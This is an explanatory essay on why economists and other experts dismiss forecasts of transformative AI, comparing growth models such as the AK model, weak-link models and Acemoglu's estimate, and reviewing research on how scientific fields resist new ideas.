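# Why expert disciplines dismiss transformative-AI forecasts, and when such dismissals have been right

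## What is a transformative-AI forecast, and what counts as dismissing one?

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence whose effect on the world is comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution. A transformative-AI forecast is an estimate of how likely such AI is to arrive by some date, or of what would happen if it did. Grant-making foundations, AI companies and independent forecasters have produced such estimates for about a decade, and some of them expect the change within decades or even years. Most economists and many experts in other fields expect a much smaller effect. The two camps often have trouble identifying where they disagree, because they mean different things by "transformative" and use "dismissal" for very different responses.

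The term "transformative AI" comes from the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined it as AI that brings on a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. Because this leaves much to judgment, Karnofsky added a longer definition with several ways to qualify. AI would count if it could do, unaided, all the work of human scientists in developing a technology that goes on to drive such a transition. It would also count if it could do, at roughly human cost, the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or that earned more than half of the world's wages. Surveillance systems or autonomous weapons would count if they became the main cause of a change that large.

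An AI could be transformative without matching people at everything. One that only read papers, proposed hypotheses and designed experiments could qualify if it sped up science enough. Transformative AI therefore differs from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means a machine that can perform any intellectual task a human can, and from superintelligence, which means an intellect far beyond a human's in virtually every domain.

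Using this definition, Karnofsky forecast at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within twenty years, by 2036. Someone disagrees with this forecast only if they put the chance well below 10%, so replying "probably not by 2036" does not contradict it.

Muehlhauser reports in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”* that most people who encounter the definition underestimate how large a change it requires, perhaps because business writers so often announce a "fourth industrial revolution" and mean something much smaller. He charted six measures of human power and well-being across recorded history. The change that followed the original Industrial Revolution was much larger than those around the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars.

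### What the growth rates mean

Economists usually measure change on this scale through gross domestic product (GDP), the value of all the final goods and services an economy produces in a year. Real GDP is GDP adjusted for inflation, and gross world product is GDP for the whole world. GDP can rise because more people work, because they have more machines, or because the same people and machines produce more. Economists measure the last of these with total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per unit of labor and capital combined. If a bakery with the same bakers and ovens makes 2% more bread than last year, its TFP has risen by 2%.

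Explosive growth means growth about ten times faster than today's. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, sets the line at 30% a year for gross world product, and Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI*, a review of the arguments by a research group that studies trends in AI, uses the same figure. Other writers settle for 20% or 15%. These numbers are hard to picture because growth compounds. An economy that grows at a rate *g* doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*) years, where ln is the natural logarithm, with the following results:

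| Annual growth | Years to double | Size after 10 years | Size after 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 28 | 1.3 times | 1.9 times |
| 15% | 5 | 4 times | 33 times |
| 30% | 2.6 | 14 times | about 700 times |

At 2.5% annual growth, a person sees the economy double two or three times in a lifetime. At 30%, it would double about as often as people now replace their phones. The economist Matt Clancy, quoted in Rinehart's (2024) *Transformative Growth with AI Is Likely. Explosive Growth Is Science Fiction*, makes the comparison in terms of technology. Income per person grew about 2% a year over the twentieth century, so ten years at 20% would bring about ninety years of progress. Clancy adds that ninety years was enough to get from covered wagons to rocket ships.

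### Definitions that already contain the growth

Some authors define transformative AI by the economic growth it causes. Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Davidson's at Open Philanthropy, used the term in a draft report for AI that drives gross world product to grow at roughly 20 to 30% a year. Davidson concludes that good reasons to expect growth of about 3% a year until 2100 would rule out explosive growth, and therefore transformative AI, this century. Under Cotra's definition, an economist who denies that explosive growth will happen also denies that transformative AI will arrive, even if they expect machines that can do every job.

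Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal (2025), in *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI*, also define the term by growth, but in total factor productivity. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) gives their threshold as at least three to five times the historical average. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) defines transformative AI without reference to growth, as a set of algorithms that lets unaided machines perform every economically valuable task better than humans.

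These definitions differ widely. Suppose that machines able to outdo people at every job arrive in 2045, that TFP growth then rises from 1% to 4% a year, and that the world economy grows at 8% a year. Transformative AI would have arrived by the definition in *The Economics of p(doom)* and by the TFP definition, but not by Cotra's.

There is no obvious way to choose among these definitions. Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal observe in *The Economics of Transformative AI* (2024), an earlier draft of their agenda, that "transformative AI" describes outcomes, while "AGI" describes the technology. They also point out that counting the share of human tasks AI can do is difficult because the list of human tasks keeps changing. Machines have probably taken over more than 80% of the work people did in 1800, and people still have jobs. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019)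 notes a different weakness in definitions by historical comparison, which is that it is unclear what a change "comparable to the industrial revolution" would amount to in practice. Still, Karnofsky's broad definition has one clear advantage in a dispute with economists, because it leaves open how fast the economy would grow.

### The links in a forecast

A full forecast is a chain of four claims: some AI system will be able to do certain work by a certain date (capability); firms, governments and households will use it (adoption); output or productivity will rise by some amount as a result (economic effect); and the change will affect things that GDP does not measure, such as the distribution of income or the balance of power between countries (wider social effect).

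Each of these can happen without the next. In Rinehart's account, electricity began to spread in the 1890s, overtook steam power around 1920 and was fully adopted only in the 1940s, half a century after the capability was available. Adoption and economic effect don't always go together either. Syverson (2026) discusses a recent rise in US productivity growth from 1.5 to 2.2% a year, which, if it lasted, would cut productivity's doubling time from about 47 years to about 32. Businesses have been adopting AI faster, but productivity growth began to accelerate when AI investment was still small, just as job changes and new businesses surged with the easing of the pandemic. It is unclear how much of the acceleration AI explains, though Syverson thinks AI's role becomes more plausible the longer the acceleration lasts. Later steps can also happen without earlier ones. The surveillance Karnofsky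 describes could remake a society without much economic growth.

The links matter because critics can agree on a forecast's overall probability while expecting very different futures. Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance that machines able to do most jobs will exist by 2045, an 80% chance that they will be widely adopted within ten years if they exist, and a 25% chance that growth will reach 30% a year if they are widely adopted. The chance of all three is 10%. Two critics might both put it at 1%. One gives the machines a 2% chance of existing by 2045 and, if they do, a 50% chance of both wide adoption and 30% growth. The other is 90% sure the machines will exist by then but almost certain that growth will stay ordinary.

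The later numbers in that example are conditional forecasts, which estimate what happens if a stated assumption holds, whether or not the forecaster believes it. A person can believe that AGI is centuries away and still have a view on what it would do to wages. Cunningham's *Taking AGI Literally* examines what would follow if computers could do every task that any human can, and treats "we'll never have AGI" as a separate question. A 2026 survey of economists likewise described a "rapid" scenario for AI in 2030 and asked what growth would follow.

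A prior is the probability a person gives a claim before considering new evidence. A reference class is the set of past cases a person compares with a new case to estimate how likely an outcome is. Superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts in public tournaments, commonly start with a reference class and adjust from there.

Forecasts of economic growth depend very heavily on the choice of reference class, and Davidson describes two. In the richest economies, income per person has grown at about 2% a year for 150 years, and a forecaster who uses those years as the reference class will expect more of the same. But over ten thousand years, growth has sped up. It took thousands of years to go from 0.03% to 0.3% a year, and only a few hundred to go from 0.3% to 3%. A forecaster who starts from that longer record will find another jump much less strange. Before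 considering any theory, Davidson starts from what he calls the ignorance story, which is that growth has accelerated before and nobody fully understands why, so nobody should rule out another acceleration or count on one.

How far the same news moves people then depends on their priors. Suppose a new AI system appears, and it was ten times more likely to appear if the world is on its way to transformative AI than if it is not. If they both reason correctly, someone who had given transformative AI a 1% chance should now give it about 9%, and someone who had given it 30% should now give it about 81%.

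### Four responses that pass for dismissal

Critics complain that economists dismiss transformative AI. They group together silence, doubt about the technology, doubt about its effects, and refusal to consider the question. These responses concern different parts of a forecast, so each calls for different evidence, and answering one often doesn't answer another.

Silence is the absence of any stated view. Davidson found an example when he looked for expert opinion on growth to the year 2100. The most comprehensive survey he could find showed respondents growth figures for 1900 to 2000 and asked a warm-up question about recent US growth. It gave them no information about advanced AI or the longer-run acceleration of growth, and it did not ask explicitly about explosive growth, so we can't tell from their answers what they thought about AI. Asking experts directly would address this silence,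 and some economists have begun to ask themselves the question. Lichtenberg (2026) reports that more than 200 of them, including 16 Nobel laureates, signed a statement in July 2026 titled "We Must Act Now", in effect admitting that their profession lacks the information it needs about AI.

Capability skepticism is doubt that AI will become able to do what the forecast assumes by the stated date. For example, the economics blog post *No, AI Will Not Take Your Job Within the next Two Years* (February 2026) argues that language models still work by predicting the next word and still make things up, so it is hard to see them replacing every bank clerk within eighteen months. Because this is a claim about what machines will be able to do by a given date, it can be checked against tests of newer systems and what has happened by that date, but not against growth theory or the history of electrification.

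Impact skepticism is doubt that very capable AI would change the economy as much or as fast as forecast. Rinehart expects AGI within his lifetime and thinks AI can revolutionize the world, yet he calls explosive growth science fiction because firms take decades to reorganize around a new technology. The relevant evidence for judging this objection is the speed of adoption, productivity statistics and the behavior of growth models when machines replace labor, not AI test scores.

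Much impact skepticism rests on the idea of a weak link, or bottleneck, which is a task that machines cannot yet do and that limits total output however cheap the other tasks become. Suppose a new drug takes five years of desk research and then five years of trials. An AI that finished the desk research in an afternoon would only halve the total time. The economist Ben Jones makes this type of argument about research in general. In *Introduction for “The Economics of Transformative AI”*, Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek summarize his view that even with unlimited machine intelligence, progress would have to wait for physical experiments, regulatory approval and human adoption. Jones grants the premise of very powerful AI and disputes what follows from it, so his skepticism is not a refusal to engage.

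Premise rejection is declining to reason from a forecast's starting assumption, rather than judging the assumption improbable and saying why. It is harder to document because people seldom announce it. In the comments on an online essay, *Four ways learning econ makes people dumber re future AI*, a self-described professor of economics writes that fellow economists typically take it for granted, "by an unspoken assumption", that AI will always be a tool in people's hands. On this account, when economists are asked about a machine that replaces workers, they answer as if it would help them. This is only one colleague's account, and another commenter disagrees, saying that most economists simply doubt superintelligence will come in the next decade or so, which would make them capability skeptics. The essay's author replies that timing cannot fully explain their response, because people who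 truly expected superintelligence in fifty years would already be thinking hard about it.

One remark can mix several of these responses. Karnofsky quotes the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who said that AI might turn evil in hundreds or perhaps thousands of years, and that this was "so far away that I don't know how to productively work on that". Giving such distant dates is capability skepticism. The rest is a decision not to pursue the question, and it rests on those dates, for which Karnofsky could find no systematic argument. Such a decision can be sensible, since nobody has time to analyze every hypothetical. But it gives a forecaster nothing to rebut, so better test scores or growth models will not change the mind of someone who has declined to consider the question.

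One can ask experts for the conditional forecast directly, as the organizers of a National Bureau of Economic Research conference at Stanford did in September 2025. They asked the invited economists to "suspend disbelief", assume that transformative AI exists, and work out what it would mean for their own fields. The assignment produced sixteen papers. An economist could accept it while thinking the assumption very unlikely.

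## How strong is the economic case against explosive growth?

Standard growth theory does not rule out explosive growth once machines can do people's work. Even Moll and Imas (2026), who think such growth very unlikely, write in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* that nothing in the theory keeps growth in single digits, and that a model they teach to undergraduates produces explosive growth from innocent-looking parameter values. The case against explosive growth therefore has to rest on how the real economy differs from the models.

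### What full automation does to growth

An economy ordinarily cannot grow for long just by adding capital, which includes machines, buildings and software. If a bakery buys a second oven for each baker, the second adds less bread than the first did, because each baker has limited time to tend them. Economists call this diminishing returns, and it happens because the number of workers does not grow along with the capital. If machines could also do the bakers' work, the bakery could double its output by doubling everything it owns, and so could the whole economy.

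Output would then be proportional to capital, an arrangement that textbooks call the AK model, and its growth rate would follow from simple bookkeeping. Each year the economy invests a share *s* of its output in new capital, while a share *d* of its existing capital wears out. If each dollar of capital yields *a* dollars of output a year, then

growth = *s* × *a* − *d*

Suppose machines do all the work in an economy that invests 25% of its output, loses 5% of its capital to wear each year, and owns capital worth three years of output, so that *a* is about 0.33. Growth is 0.25 × 0.33 − 0.05, or about 3% a year, which is no faster than now. The values for investment, wear and capital are ordinary for a rich country. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) uses 20% investment and capital worth two and a half years of output in its model of the US economy, which also gives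 3%.

For growth to reach 30%, *s* × *a* would have to be 0.35. Saving more would not be enough, because an economy that invested all its output would still grow at only 28%. If investment stayed at 25% of output, *a* would have to rise from 0.33 to 1.4. A dollar of capital would have to produce a dollar of output in about nine months, compared with about three years today.

Whether AI could cause explosive growth depends mostly on the cost of a machine that replaces a worker. In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) use US data to calculate how low that cost must be. In their model, which includes no technological progress, growth passes 30% a year if an AI system able to do one worker's job costs less than $150,000 × *s*^(10/7), where *s* is the saving rate. At a saving rate of 25%, the threshold is about $21,000. They estimate the actual cost at about $15,000,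 based on hardware prices at the time and the assumption that AI software becomes as efficient as the human brain.

But this calculation assumes an unusual economy, with far less equipment per worker than today's. On Erdil and Besiroglu's figures, the US now has about $424,000 of capital per worker. In their model, growth is fastest when 70% of investment goes to AI workers and 30% to everything else, which leaves each $15,000 AI worker with about $6,400 of buildings, vehicles and tools. A software firm could perhaps run with so little, but a hospital or a steelworks probably couldn't. If AI workers need anything like the equipment people now use, *a* stays close to 0.33 and growth stays close to 3%.

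Restrepo (2025) gets a related result in *We Won't be Missed*, with computing power in place of capital. Restrepo assumes AGI that can do all useful work given enough computing power, and separates bottleneck work from supplementary work. Bottleneck work, such as producing energy or moving goods, has to expand for the economy to keep growing, while supplementary work, such as crafts or hospitality, does not. The economy eventually automates all the bottleneck work, and output then grows at the same rate as computing power.

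By Restrepo's figures, the world's computing power grew a thousandfold between 1980 and 2007, or about 29% a year, which is very close to explosive growth if it continued. But computing was a small part of the economy then, so it could outgrow the rest by taking a larger share of investment. Once computing makes up most of the economy, the money for new chips has to come from what the existing chips produce, and the growth equation above applies again.

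### When growth accelerates without limit

Growth in the AK model can be fast, but it is steady. For growth to keep speeding up, AI has to improve technology as well as supply labor. Davidson's report explains the mechanism through history. For thousands of years, new ideas raised output, higher output fed more people, and more people had more ideas, so growth sped up. From about 1880, people in richer countries had fewer children as output rose, which broke this loop, and growth in the leading economies settled at a steady rate. AI systems could restore the loop, because an economy with more output can build more of them. Without them, the same theory predicts slower growth as population growth slows, and Davidson considers stagnation this century highly plausible too.

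Ideas get harder to find, which works against the loop. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) cites an estimate that US research productivity halves every 13 years, so the country has to keep doubling its research effort to sustain steady growth.

Erdil and Besiroglu state how these two forces have to balance. They write output as *A* × *K*^β, where *A* is total factor productivity, *K* is capital including AI workers, and β measures how strongly output responds to capital. If β is 1, doubling capital doubles output. Let *r* be the percentage by which productivity eventually rises when research spending rises by 1%. Growth then accelerates without limit if

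*r* + β > 1

They take *r* to be 0.32, an estimate from US data, so acceleration requires a β above 0.68.

Doubling both capital and research spending shows why. If β is 1, the extra capital doubles output and the extra research raises it another 25%, to 2.5 times its old level. Output per unit of capital is now higher, so the next doubling comes sooner. If β is 0.6, output rises to only 1.9 times its old level, each round yields a little less than the last, and the acceleration dies out.

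Taken literally, this kind of acceleration leads to infinite output on a particular date, which no real economy could produce. This is one of the objections Davidson discusses. A more sensible reading is that growth keeps rising until something outside the model, such as an energy shortage, stops it.

The condition also doesn't determine how long acceleration takes. Jones and Tonetti estimate the years until growth explodes in the model as roughly 1 / ((*R* − 1) × *g*), where *R* is the strength of the feedback and *g* is the initial growth rate. With initial growth of 4.2%, that is about 23 years if *R* is 2.06 and about 80 years if *R* is 1.3. A forecaster could therefore be right that growth will accelerate without limit but wrong about growth rates this century.

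*The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* objects that in the AK model, diminishing returns eventually slow growth if β is even slightly below 1. That is true when capital is the only source of feedback, but when research is included, any β above 0.68 is enough for explosive growth. The essay's other objection is harder to answer. The 0.68 threshold relies on an estimate of 0.32 from an economy in which people do the research, and the essay predicts that this figure will fall toward zero as AI researchers multiply. If it fell to 0.05, β would have to exceed 0.95. Nobody has data on research by billions of machines, and Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledge that they are using growth models far outside the conditions in which economists have tested them. Restrepo, for example, finds that automated science sustains exponential growth but does not lead to an explosion.

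The same condition helps assess the objection that land, energy and minerals will run short. If inputs that nobody can make more of earn 10% of all income, β is about 0.9, still well above the threshold. But their share may not stay at 10%. If nothing can replace energy, its share of income grows as everything else becomes abundant, β falls, and the acceleration eventually stops. Erdil and Besiroglu reasonably complain that people who invoke physical limits seldom calculate how much growth those limits would allow.

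### Acemoglu's multiplication

The best-known low estimate comes from the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu, who in 2024 forecast that AI would raise TFP by about 0.66% in total over ten years. The economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula in the same year and got 6.8%. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* sets out the four numbers that each multiplied together:

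| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP in tasks AI could affect | 20% | 60% |
| Share of those tasks worth automating | 23% | 50% |
| Average cost saving | 27% | 40% |
| Labor's share of the value produced | 53.5% | 57% |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% |

Acemoglu estimates that AI can be used profitably in 4.6% of the economy (20% × 23%). Savings of 27% on that work come to 1.2%, but labor accounts for only about half the value, so the gain falls to 0.66%. Each of Aghion and Bunel's inputs is at most three times as large as Acemoglu's, but their product is ten times as large.

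Critics say both estimates leave out AI's most important effect. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects that Acemoglu claims to cover AI's effects on the whole economy but omits its effect on research, the channel through which growth could accelerate.

The formula also could not produce explosive growth even if explosive growth were on its way. Suppose AI affected every task, every task were worth automating, and AI cut the cost of labor to nothing. The product would then equal labor's share, which gives a gain of 57% over ten years, or about 4.6% a year. This is because the multiplication is an approximation for small changes. It leaves out the reinvestment of gains in more machines, which drives growth in the AK model.

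Acemoglu's 0.66% is a forecast about AI that does a modest share of today's tasks somewhat more cheaply. An economist who expects AI to stay that limited for ten years has a good reason to expect little growth from it. But this forecast rests mostly on skepticism about AI's capabilities, so it is very weak evidence about how much growth would come from machines that can do everything.

### Weak links

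Weak links hold back total output more when tasks are poor substitutes for one another, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. At an elasticity of zero, tasks combine in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. Below one, every task is a weak link to some degree. At one or more, enough of one task can make up for a shortage of another.

Consider an economy with two equally important tasks, writing software and delivering goods, and an elasticity of one half. If the economy completes *x* units of software and *y* units of delivery, then

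output = 1 / (0.5/*x* + 0.5/*y*)

With one unit each of software and delivery, output is 1. If the amount of delivery stays the same, ten times as much software raises output to 1.8. Free and unlimited software raises it to 2, after which better software adds nothing. If all the programmers then became drivers and doubled deliveries, output would reach 4. From then on, the economy could grow only as fast as delivery improved.

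Jones and Tonetti apply this logic to the United States. Software accounts for about 2% of GDP, so infinitely productive software would raise GDP by about 2% at an elasticity of 0.5. They also suppose that AI becomes infinitely productive at all cognitive labor, which they put at a third of GDP. GDP then rises by only 18% at their preferred elasticity of 0.3, by 50% at 0.5, and more than triples at 0.75.

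The result depends heavily on the elasticity of substitution, and economists have not settled on its value. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) uses one half and reports that published estimates range from below one to above one. Some evidence suggests a low value. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Chad Jones, 2026) notes that people now carry 100 million times as many transistors in their pockets as in the early 1970s, yet information technology's share of the US economy has stayed between roughly 3 and 4.5% since 1985. If computing could readily substitute for other inputs, that share should have grown enormously.

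However, a ceiling on output does not limit how fast the economy can approach it. Doubling output in five years requires growth of about 15% a year, and quadrupling it requires about 32%. Even with severe weak links, explosive growth is possible for a while if machines take over tasks quickly enough.

Jones and Tonetti estimate the speed from history. They asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in several industries and judge how far machines had taken over each one at different dates, a step they call heroic. Across their sectors, machines improved at their tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people improved at theirs. If machines had taken over no new tasks after 1950, American private business would have lost at least 87% of its TFP growth since then. But the method is fragile. If ChatGPT's automation rates are twice the true ones, the minimum gap between the two rates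 of improvement in private business shrinks from 3.6 points to 0.1.

They then run the model forward, letting machines take over tasks in research as well as production. If automation continues at its pace across private business, growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than on the current trend. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential task always needs a person. Jones's updated growth figures for this faster case are 7.3% in 2030 and 13% in 2040.

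In this work's central case, the share of tasks that need people shrinks toward zero without ever reaching it, and growth approaches a long-run rate of 19% a year over well over a century. Jones summarizes the results as "Growth could indeed explode — but slowly!" People nonetheless often cite the work, subtitled "How Weak Links Tame the Growth Explosion", as a case against explosive growth.

### Replies to the weak-link argument

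*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) argues that this model contains nothing specific to AI and that an economist could have built it ten years ago. In the model, new ideas improve machines at all tasks together, whereas real firms would aim their research at whichever bottleneck was costing them most. It has a single stock of ideas, so it cannot represent AI that improves AI in particular. It also has no separate stock of digital workers that investment could expand. Its research parameters come from decades when people did the research, but AI may help scientists search and combine earlier work far better.

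Most of these points imply that growth would accelerate sooner, and the incentive to aim research at bottlenecks seems too obvious to leave out of a model. But Coey concedes that "it takes a model to beat a model" and has not built an alternative.

*Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) accepts Jones's model almost entirely. Its author expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, because general-purpose robots should match a typical person's labor by around 2030. The slow improvement of human workers would then no longer hold the economy back, and the remaining weak links would be things like energy. Jones and Tonetti expect that for at least several decades people will keep some jobs, such as rewiring a renovated building or helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. The author thinks this difference explains nearly all of the disagreement about growth. That seems right,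 but the evidence for the 2030 date is thin, consisting largely of rapid progress on cognitive tests and the claim that physical work will follow the same pattern. Jones points out that driverless cars have taken more than 20 years to develop since a 2005 race organized by DARPA, a US military research agency.

Other models suggest that partial automation could be enough for explosive growth. *Full Automation is Unlikely and Unnecessary for Explosive Growth* reports simulations in which AI can never do some tasks. If AI can eventually do 80% of tasks, growth peaks at 44% a year and stays in double digits from 2038 to 2052. The peak is 23% if AI can do 60% of tasks, and 6% if it can do 20%. After the boom, the economy slows to the pace of its slowest task. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a recent growth model, by Davidson and others, in which sufficiently fast automation can produce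 even an infinite acceleration despite bottlenecks.

GATE, a model from Epoch AI, combines standard economics with assumptions about AI hardware and software. In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) report that growth in the model can pass 20% once AI can do 30% of tasks, but that growth above 30% requires AI that can do about 50 to 70% of them. They then added three obstacles: developers capture only part of the value they create, investors are unsure how much AI can automate, and workers cannot switch tasks. With these obstacles, growth still reached 12% when AI could do 40% of tasks.

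The models differ in how easily tasks replace one another and in how fast automation proceeds:

| Model | Elasticity | Assumed automation | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and Tonetti, slow case | 0.3 | Continues at the pace of private business | 2.5% in 2075 |
| Jones and Tonetti, fast case | 0.3 | Machines everywhere improve like computers | 9.6% in 2040 |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme scenario | 0.5 | AI does almost half of cognitive work by 2030 | 15% in 2030 |
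| Potlogea and Ho, GATE default | about 0.6 | AI can do 30% of tasks | above 20% |

GATE deserves less trust on timing than on the general point. By default it predicts 23% growth in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho call extremely unlikely. It also implies that the world should have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, about fifty times the largest commitments they could identify. They cannot fully explain the difference. Investors may be making a huge mistake, or the model may leave out costs that investors can see, such as the cost of robots for physical work, which GATE does not model explicitly.

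### Moll and Imas's five assumptions

Moll and Imas call themselves extremely bullish on AI and think an explosion in capabilities is already happening. Yet they suggest a baseline of 4 to 5% economic growth over the next 10 to 15 years, and they have bet that growth will stay below 15% through 2033.

They first ask readers to estimate how rich the world will be in 15 years, then to work out the growth rate that implies. Doubling in that time takes only 4.7% a year, while double-digit rates soon compound to enormous multiples. This is a good check on careless forecasts, but a surprisingly large number doesn't by itself show that a forecast is wrong. At 2% a year, income per person grows about twentyfold in 150 years, which few people in 1870 would have found easy to believe.

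Their main argument is that double-digit growth requires five assumptions to all hold at once. The first is fast automation across the whole economy, including building sites and care homes. This assumption raises the disagreement about robots and adoption again. Moll and Imas expect AI to affect growth with "long and variable lags".

The second assumption is that people keep spending heavily on whatever machines produce. GDP growth is roughly an average of growth in different sectors, weighted by how much people spend on each. Suppose automated goods make up 10% of spending and their output doubles in a year, while output of everything else grows by 2%. The economy grows by about 12%. If automated goods become so cheap that they make up only 3% of spending, the same growth rates raise GDP by about 5%.

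Spending might shift toward what Imas, on the Dwarkesh Podcast, calls the relational sector, which covers goods and services that people value partly because a human was involved. It is unclear how far this shift would go. Restrepo asks whether anyone would insist on a human therapist over a tireless AI team that knows them perfectly, or deny a sick child better care because it lacked a human touch. Some people would surely insist on the therapist, but this would hold down growth only if they kept devoting a large share of their spending to such services.

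The third assumption is that someone buys the output and that firms invest to produce it. *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* quotes the writer Martin Ford's warning that workers who lose their incomes to machines are also customers. But investment is also spending. In the AK model, the owners of machines buy more machines, so growth can continue while most people's share of income shrinks. *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* objects that endless investment without consumers leads to collapsing profits and empty buildings, like China's ghost cities. But it treats a shortage of demand as a short-run problem that governments and central banks can correct, which makes it a poor reason to expect slow growth for decades.

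The fourth assumption is that AI-driven cyberattacks do not destroy too much of what the economy produces. Weak links make this worry more serious, because an attacker can do great damage by breaking one essential link, while large gains in output require improving nearly all of them. Jones therefore expects the harms from AI to arrive faster than the benefits. A single attack would lower output once, and the economy could then recover. Attacks would keep growth low for years only if they recurred or frightened firms out of using AI.

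The fifth assumption is that AI automates research and so makes technology improve explosively. Korinek and colleagues find only a small effect by 2030, because physical tasks still limit research. In all three of their scenarios, automated research raises labor productivity by well under 1%. They say this is probably a lower bound, because their model omits some of the feedback between research and automation.

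But double-digit growth doesn't require the fifth assumption. The extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues reaches 15% growth in 2030 with almost no contribution from research. GATE and Erdil and Besiroglu's calculation with cheap AI workers both reach 30% growth without any growth in TFP. Explosive growth needs either very cheap machine labor or rapidly improving technology, but Moll and Imas treat rapidly improving technology as a requirement in every case.

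Multiplying five separate probabilities together to get a tiny one would be a mistake, because they aren't independent. If AI spreads through the whole economy within a few years, the machines are probably cheap and capable, which also makes heavy investment and automated research more likely.

### Which objections deny explosive growth and which delay it

An objection to explosive growth has to identify something that would hold growth down permanently. Tasks that machines can never do are not enough by themselves, because the economy can still boom while machines take over the rest. They rule out explosive growth only if automation is also slow, or if the remaining tasks are a large part of the economy. A lasting shift of spending toward human services could hold growth down, and so could scarce energy or land, if the scarcity took hold before growth reached 30%. Regulation could too, though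 Erdil and Besiroglu think it would generally require lasting cooperation among the world's governments. Falling returns to research would rule out endless acceleration, but cheap AI workers could still cause explosive growth.

Slow adoption, difficult robotics and weak demand only delay explosive growth. Weak links also only delay it if machines eventually take them over, as they do in Jones and Tonetti's fast case. Acemoglu's estimate covers ten years and an AI that does relatively little, so it is not evidence about what happens later.

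The objections that explosive growth will be delayed are much better supported than the objections that it will never happen. The first kind rest on a century of data about how slowly machines take over work. The second mostly depend on guesses about what people will want, or what machines will never do, in an economy nobody has seen. Together they make a strong case against 30% growth in the next ten years and a weak one against it by 2100. Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even. Moll and Imas say they will not argue about what the economy might look like in 2080 or 2100, so an economist could accept everything they write about the next 15 years and also accept those odds.

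## Why do established disciplines resist radical forecasts?

The economic arguments against explosive growth are strong for the next ten years and weak for the rest of the century, so they can't fully explain why some economists dismiss the idea at any date. Since at least the 1960s, sociologists have studied how scientists respond to unwelcome ideas, and they point to habits of thought, professional rank and career incentives. Resistance may also be mostly good judgment.

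### Shared assumptions

Scholars had long studied how religion and ideology held back new science. In "Resistance by Scientists to Scientific Discovery" (*Science*, 1961), the sociologist Bernard Barber argued that they had neglected resistance from scientists themselves. He traced this resistance to the theories scientists already held, their ideas about proper method, and social factors such as the discoverer's rank. His historical cases show that such resistance happens, but not how often.

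A year later, Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* explained why competent and honest scientists would behave this way. Scientists in a mature field share what Kuhn called a paradigm, a set of theories, methods and model solutions that they learn as students. The paradigm shapes which problems they think are worth working on and what they accept as a solution. When a result doesn't fit, they first suspect that the result is wrong. Kuhn thought this stubbornness was useful, because a field that dropped its theories at every odd measurement would never work any of them out in detail. According to *Challenging dominant physics paradigms*, most scientists also have little career incentive to examine unconventional ideas, although many well-qualified physicists doubt long-established theories.

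Forecasts are at a particular disadvantage because scientists judge a theory above all by the number and variety of observations that support it, as *Paradigms in Science* explains. A successful prediction of something new impresses them most. An experiment can persuade doubters of a new theory in physics, but the decisive observation for a forecast of explosive growth comes only when growth takes off. Until then, forecasters can cite indirect signs, such as rising investment in AI.

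### What happens when a leading scientist dies

*Obstructions to new ideas*, a set of lecture slides, compares a scientist's view of a field to a first language, because it matures early in a career, perhaps by the age of 30, and later ideas sound foreign. The physicist Max Planck had earlier argued that a new truth wins because its opponents eventually die and a new generation grows up familiar with it, an idea now called Planck's principle.

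If Planck was right, older scientists should be slower to accept revolutionary ideas. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) reports that researchers who tested this found little support for it. The paper examines what happened to a field when one of its leaders died, because powerful individuals might matter more in everyday science, where no new truth is so overwhelming that scientists have to accept it.

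"Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?" examined 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research. It used an algorithm that groups papers by subject matter, regardless of who cites or works with whom, to find 3,076 small subfields in which these stars had worked. It matched these subfields with about 31,000 similar ones whose stars had not died, then compared how output changed in the two groups, excluding the stars' own papers.

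After a star scientist died, the number of papers by the star's former co-authors fell by 20.7% relative to the comparison subfields, while the number by everyone else rose by 8.6%. Among papers by non-collaborators, the number that later ranked in the most cited 1% rose by about 38%, while the number in the bottom quarter did not increase. Most of the new authors had published little or nothing in the subfield before.

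Few of the stars had been in a position to block outsiders directly. In the five years before they died, only three of the 452 sat on the panels that review grants for the US National Institutes of Health, and another three edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues think that outsiders were reluctant to challenge a famous figure. The increase was larger when the dead scientist had been especially eminent, and smaller when the star's co-authors held influential positions, but these are only correlations.

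The study supports Planck less than its title suggests. It counted who published, so it can't show whether anyone changed their mind. The newcomers brought in fresher ideas but mostly did not overturn what the subfield believed. They had moved from other subfields and published no more in total than before, so science as a whole may not have gained. Most of the effect came from star scientists who died relatively young, which fits badly with the idea that older scientists hold back new ideas.

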